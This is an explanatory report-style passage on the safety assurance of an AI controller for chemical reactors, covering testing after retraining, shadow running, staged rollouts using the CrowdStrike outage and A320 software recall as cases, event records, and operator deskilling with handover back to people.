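Unlike a valve, a trained model doesn't wear out. If it is left unchanged, it will give the same answer to the same readings years later, but the readings and the plant change. A pressure gauge may read higher as it ages, or managers may start running the reactor at 155 degrees instead of 150.

Adelard notes that a model usually performs best in situations that were common in its training data. A claim about its performance therefore depends on both the range of inputs and how often each situation occurs. Training on more varied data can make the model more tolerant of change, but may make it less accurate in everyday operation.

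The plant produces thousands of normal readings a day, so comparing each week's readings with the training data can reveal a drifting gauge. But if a new catalyst made overheating develop twice as fast without changing the normal readings, the comparison would not reveal it. Engineers should therefore run new simulated demands after any change to the plant's equipment, materials or operating limits.

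Adelard warns that test results apply only to the version of the model tested, because retraining removes some errors and adds others, sometimes in situations unrelated to the change. With conventional software, engineers can more easily show that a correction affects only one part of the program.

Suppose a model has handled 299 simulated overheatings without a failure, enough to support a claim of at most one failure in a hundred. That result doesn't apply to a retrained version. Testing the new version on the same 299 cases counts only if the developers kept them out of its training and didn't use them to choose between candidate models. If the new version fails a case and the developers correct it, passing that case the next time proves very little. Each version therefore needs a test set that its developers haven't seen.

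### Trying out a new version

In shadow running, the new version reads live data and engineers record its decisions, but it isn't connected to the valves. This shows how it handles real noise, missing readings and delays, and how often it would have shut down a reactor by mistake. Six months on all twelve reactors provides six reactor-years of experience. If the new version raises no false alarms in that time, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one per reactor every two years. To claim fewer than one every ten years, they would need two and a half years of shadow running without a false alarm.

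Shadow running provides almost no evidence about missed overheatings, since six reactor-years would produce only 0.6 of them on average. It also can't show how the reactor would respond to the new version's actions.

Replaying past demands helps with the first problem. Engineers feed the new version the recorded readings from old overheatings and check that it would have acted in time. But twelve reactors produce only about 36 overheatings in thirty years, and passing all 36 supports a claim of, at best, about one failure in twelve overheatings. The recordings also reflect the old system's actions, so if the new version would have acted later, the engineers need a simulator to find out what would have happened in between.

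In fault injection, engineers deliberately freeze a thermometer's reading, delay messages or cut the power. This is the best way to test fallbacks because engineers don't have to wait for equipment to break, but it covers only the faults they think of.

These trials should start on equipment built for testing, then move to realistic systems outside production, and only then to production, as CISA and its partners advise.

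### CrowdStrike's missing check

CrowdStrike's Falcon software automatically detects and blocks attacks on computers. On 19 July 2024, a faulty configuration file for Falcon crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Falcon contains AI models, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this kind of file as separate from those models.

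The fault had been there since February, when CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule. The definition of these rules listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The early rules had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st position, so the program never needed the missing input. One of the rules released on 19 July required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list of inputs and Windows crashed.

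A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later. The company's automated tests had used 12 fixed cases, all with the wildcard. A separate validation program had checked the new file, but it also assumed there would be 21 inputs. CrowdStrike ran stress tests with fault injection on each new version of the Falcon software before Microsoft certified it, but the certification tests used only the configuration files that existed at the time.

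CrowdStrike released the rules because of its tests in March, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier releases, according to a company statement quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The earlier releases were weak evidence because they had never used the 21st input.

CrowdStrike did not release the file in stages. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing on restart before they could receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of computers were online. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when and where to install them.

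### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the US investigators' account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported instead that nobody was hurt.

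On 28 November, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. It suspected that the problem lay in software version L104 in the elevator aileron computers, which help control pitch and roll. The European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) told technicians to deal with both of these computers on each aircraft, so both computers in the redundant pair could have the suspect version.

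Most airlines could return to the previous version, L103+, fairly quickly. The FAA estimated three hours of work for each of about 550 American aircraft. According to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change when Airbus reported on progress. But FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as designed to protect against in-flight loss of control, so going back meant giving up that safety improvement.

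Investigators have not published a final explanation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor". EASA's notice about the directive is worded less cautiously and refers to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". The directive also allows airlines to install later approved versions instead of L103+.

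Software could make a computer more sensitive to radiation. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single particle can flip a bit in a memory cell or processor. Redundant channels can outvote the corrupted one, and a program can store three copies of each critical value and repair a damaged one. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without enough of this protection, but acknowledges that this is a guess.

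### Releasing updates in stages

A trial on a few hundred computers would almost certainly have revealed the CrowdStrike fault, because it appeared so quickly. A staged rollout would have been much less useful against the suspected A320 fault, which needed a rare trigger. If airlines had first installed L104 on 60 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, they would have logged 14,400 flight hours in a month. A month without trouble would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only faults that occur more often than about once in 4,800 flight hours.

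To protect the plant against both kinds of fault, the managers could install an update on one channel of one reactor, then on one channel of every reactor, and only later on the second channels. Each stage should include the conditions the update might mishandle, such as a startup or a lost sensor. They should decide beforehand which results would stop the release. They should treat new alarm limits, configuration files and model weights like new code.

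Rollback has to work even when the update has disabled the controller. The controller should therefore store the previous version and reload it automatically if the new one fails to start. The plant needs to keep the exact file of a trained model, because retraining may not reproduce it.

Keeping one channel on the previous version leaves its known faults in place, but this can add little risk. Suppose one such fault makes the old version miss 2 overheatings in 1,000. If both channels run that version, the pair's failure probability rises from 9.6×10⁻⁴ to about 3.0×10⁻³. If the other channel runs a version without the fault, it misses only 8.8×10⁻³ of those overheatings, so the fault adds 0.002 × 0.0088, or about 2×10⁻⁵, to the pair's failure probability. Keeping the old version in one channel also prevents a fault that exists only in the update from disabling both.

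This doesn't work for every known fault. If the old version causes false shutdowns, it will keep causing them, because either channel can close the feed. If the old version has a security hole, an attacker may still be able to exploit it. The two versions probably also share most of their code, so some faults will affect both.

Waiting also has a price. Leaving the 2-in-1,000 fault in both channels of all twelve reactors for a month costs

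12 × 0.1 × 0.002 × 1,000 ÷ 12 = 0.2 units,

or $2,000, so a month of caution is cheap. If the fault instead makes the system miss one overheating in ten, the same month costs $100,000. The managers should then shorten the stages, or run the reactors more gently until the correction is in place.

### Records worth keeping

The plant should record the software version with every event, or it will mix the histories of different models. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.

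| Record | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | The process has become less stable, perhaps because of the AI controlling it | The process is steadier, or the system is failing to detect hazards |
| Late or missed responses | Valves are sticking, messages are slow or the model no longer suits the plant | Maintenance has helped, or there were fewer demands |
| Spurious actions | A sensor is failing or the inputs have drifted | A repair worked, or somebody relaxed a limit |
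| Overrides later judged right | The automation is making more mistakes | It has improved, or operators have stopped checking it |
| Overrides later judged wrong | The display or training is misleading operators | Operators understand the system better, or have stopped intervening |
| Bypass hours | Equipment needs more repair, or false shutdowns are annoying the staff | Maintenance is quicker, or people aren't recording bypasses |

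Even a few events can be informative. Twelve reactors are expected to have 1.2 overheatings a year between them, and four or more would happen by chance in only about one year in thirty. If a system that supposedly fails once in 1,000 demands fails on one of its first ten, either something very unlikely has happened or the claim is wrong. Response times can give an earlier warning. A valve that used to close in three seconds and now takes six still works, but it needs attention.

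Someone who wasn't on shift should judge the overrides, using both the readings the operator had at the time and any later findings. Cancelling a needed shutdown is still wrong even if the reactor happens to cool down by itself.

### Losing the skill to take over

CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, but they give no data. Evidence from other fields suggests that this could happen, but it doesn't show how quickly plant operators would lose these skills.

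*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports how 16 airline pilots performed in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and control skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The study was small and didn't follow pilots over time, but it suggests that thinking skills fade before hand-flying skills.

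Accidents are harder to interpret. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected after ice blocked its speed sensors. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in manual handling at high altitude, so they may never have learned the skill rather than lost it to automation.

The most direct evidence about AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

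The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between them. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. Experts would also be unlikely to lose a skill in three months. They may have searched less carefully because they had become used to the highlighting. That would be easier to reverse, but just as harmful when the AI is unavailable.

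New operators may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group scored 50% on a test afterwards and the other group scored 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The experiment covered one short task, but new operators, like the developers, need to learn how to find faults.

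Plants should therefore train operators to diagnose faults as well as close valves. The simulator test with a false reading can become a regular drill. The instructor would also switch off the automation without warning, and the crew would have to stabilise the reactor. CISA and its partners suggest teaching staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including vibration and their own senses. On the real plant, operators can run the process without the AI while the conventional trip stays on. Some of these drills should last through a shift change and include the newest operators.

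These drills have little value as protection against the rare occasions when a good automatic trip fails. If operators' chance of failing rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the extra loss across twelve reactors with such trips is only about 0.5 units a year. But suppose an AI is the only automatic detector, and the managers have to withdraw it for a month while the reactors keep running. The same loss of skill then costs

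12 × 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) × 1,000 ÷ 12 = 40 units,

or $400,000. The drills pay off mainly by letting the plant switch the AI off when it needs to.

### Handing the response back to people

The records and drills provide new values for the original decision rule. Suppose the automatic response now causes 1.2 false shutdowns a year on each reactor instead of 0.2, and each costs 10 units. The yearly cost of 12 units exceeds the gain of 9.9, so unless the managers can repair the automatic response, they should return the task to the operators.

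That gain assumes that operators still fail only one time in ten. If they fail 8 of 40 drills, their estimated failure probability is 0.2, the gain from automation is 19.9 units, and keeping the faulty system becomes the better choice under the rule. Neglecting operator training can therefore make faulty automation look worth keeping. The true failure probability could reasonably lie between about 0.1 and 0.35.

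Even if the calculation favours a handover, operators must first have passed recent drills within the time available, using instruments that don't share the automation's fault. There must also be enough of them to handle every affected reactor at once. The handover should happen while the process is stable, with a clear message about which actions the operators must now take themselves.

Managers should agree in advance on the events that call for withdrawing the AI before anyone finishes the calculation, such as a missed demand, inputs outside the tested range, or a model version that nobody can identify. A conventional trip should then take over if it can do the job. If it can't, and overheating would leave the operator only two minutes to respond, the managers should stop the reactor until the automatic protection works again.
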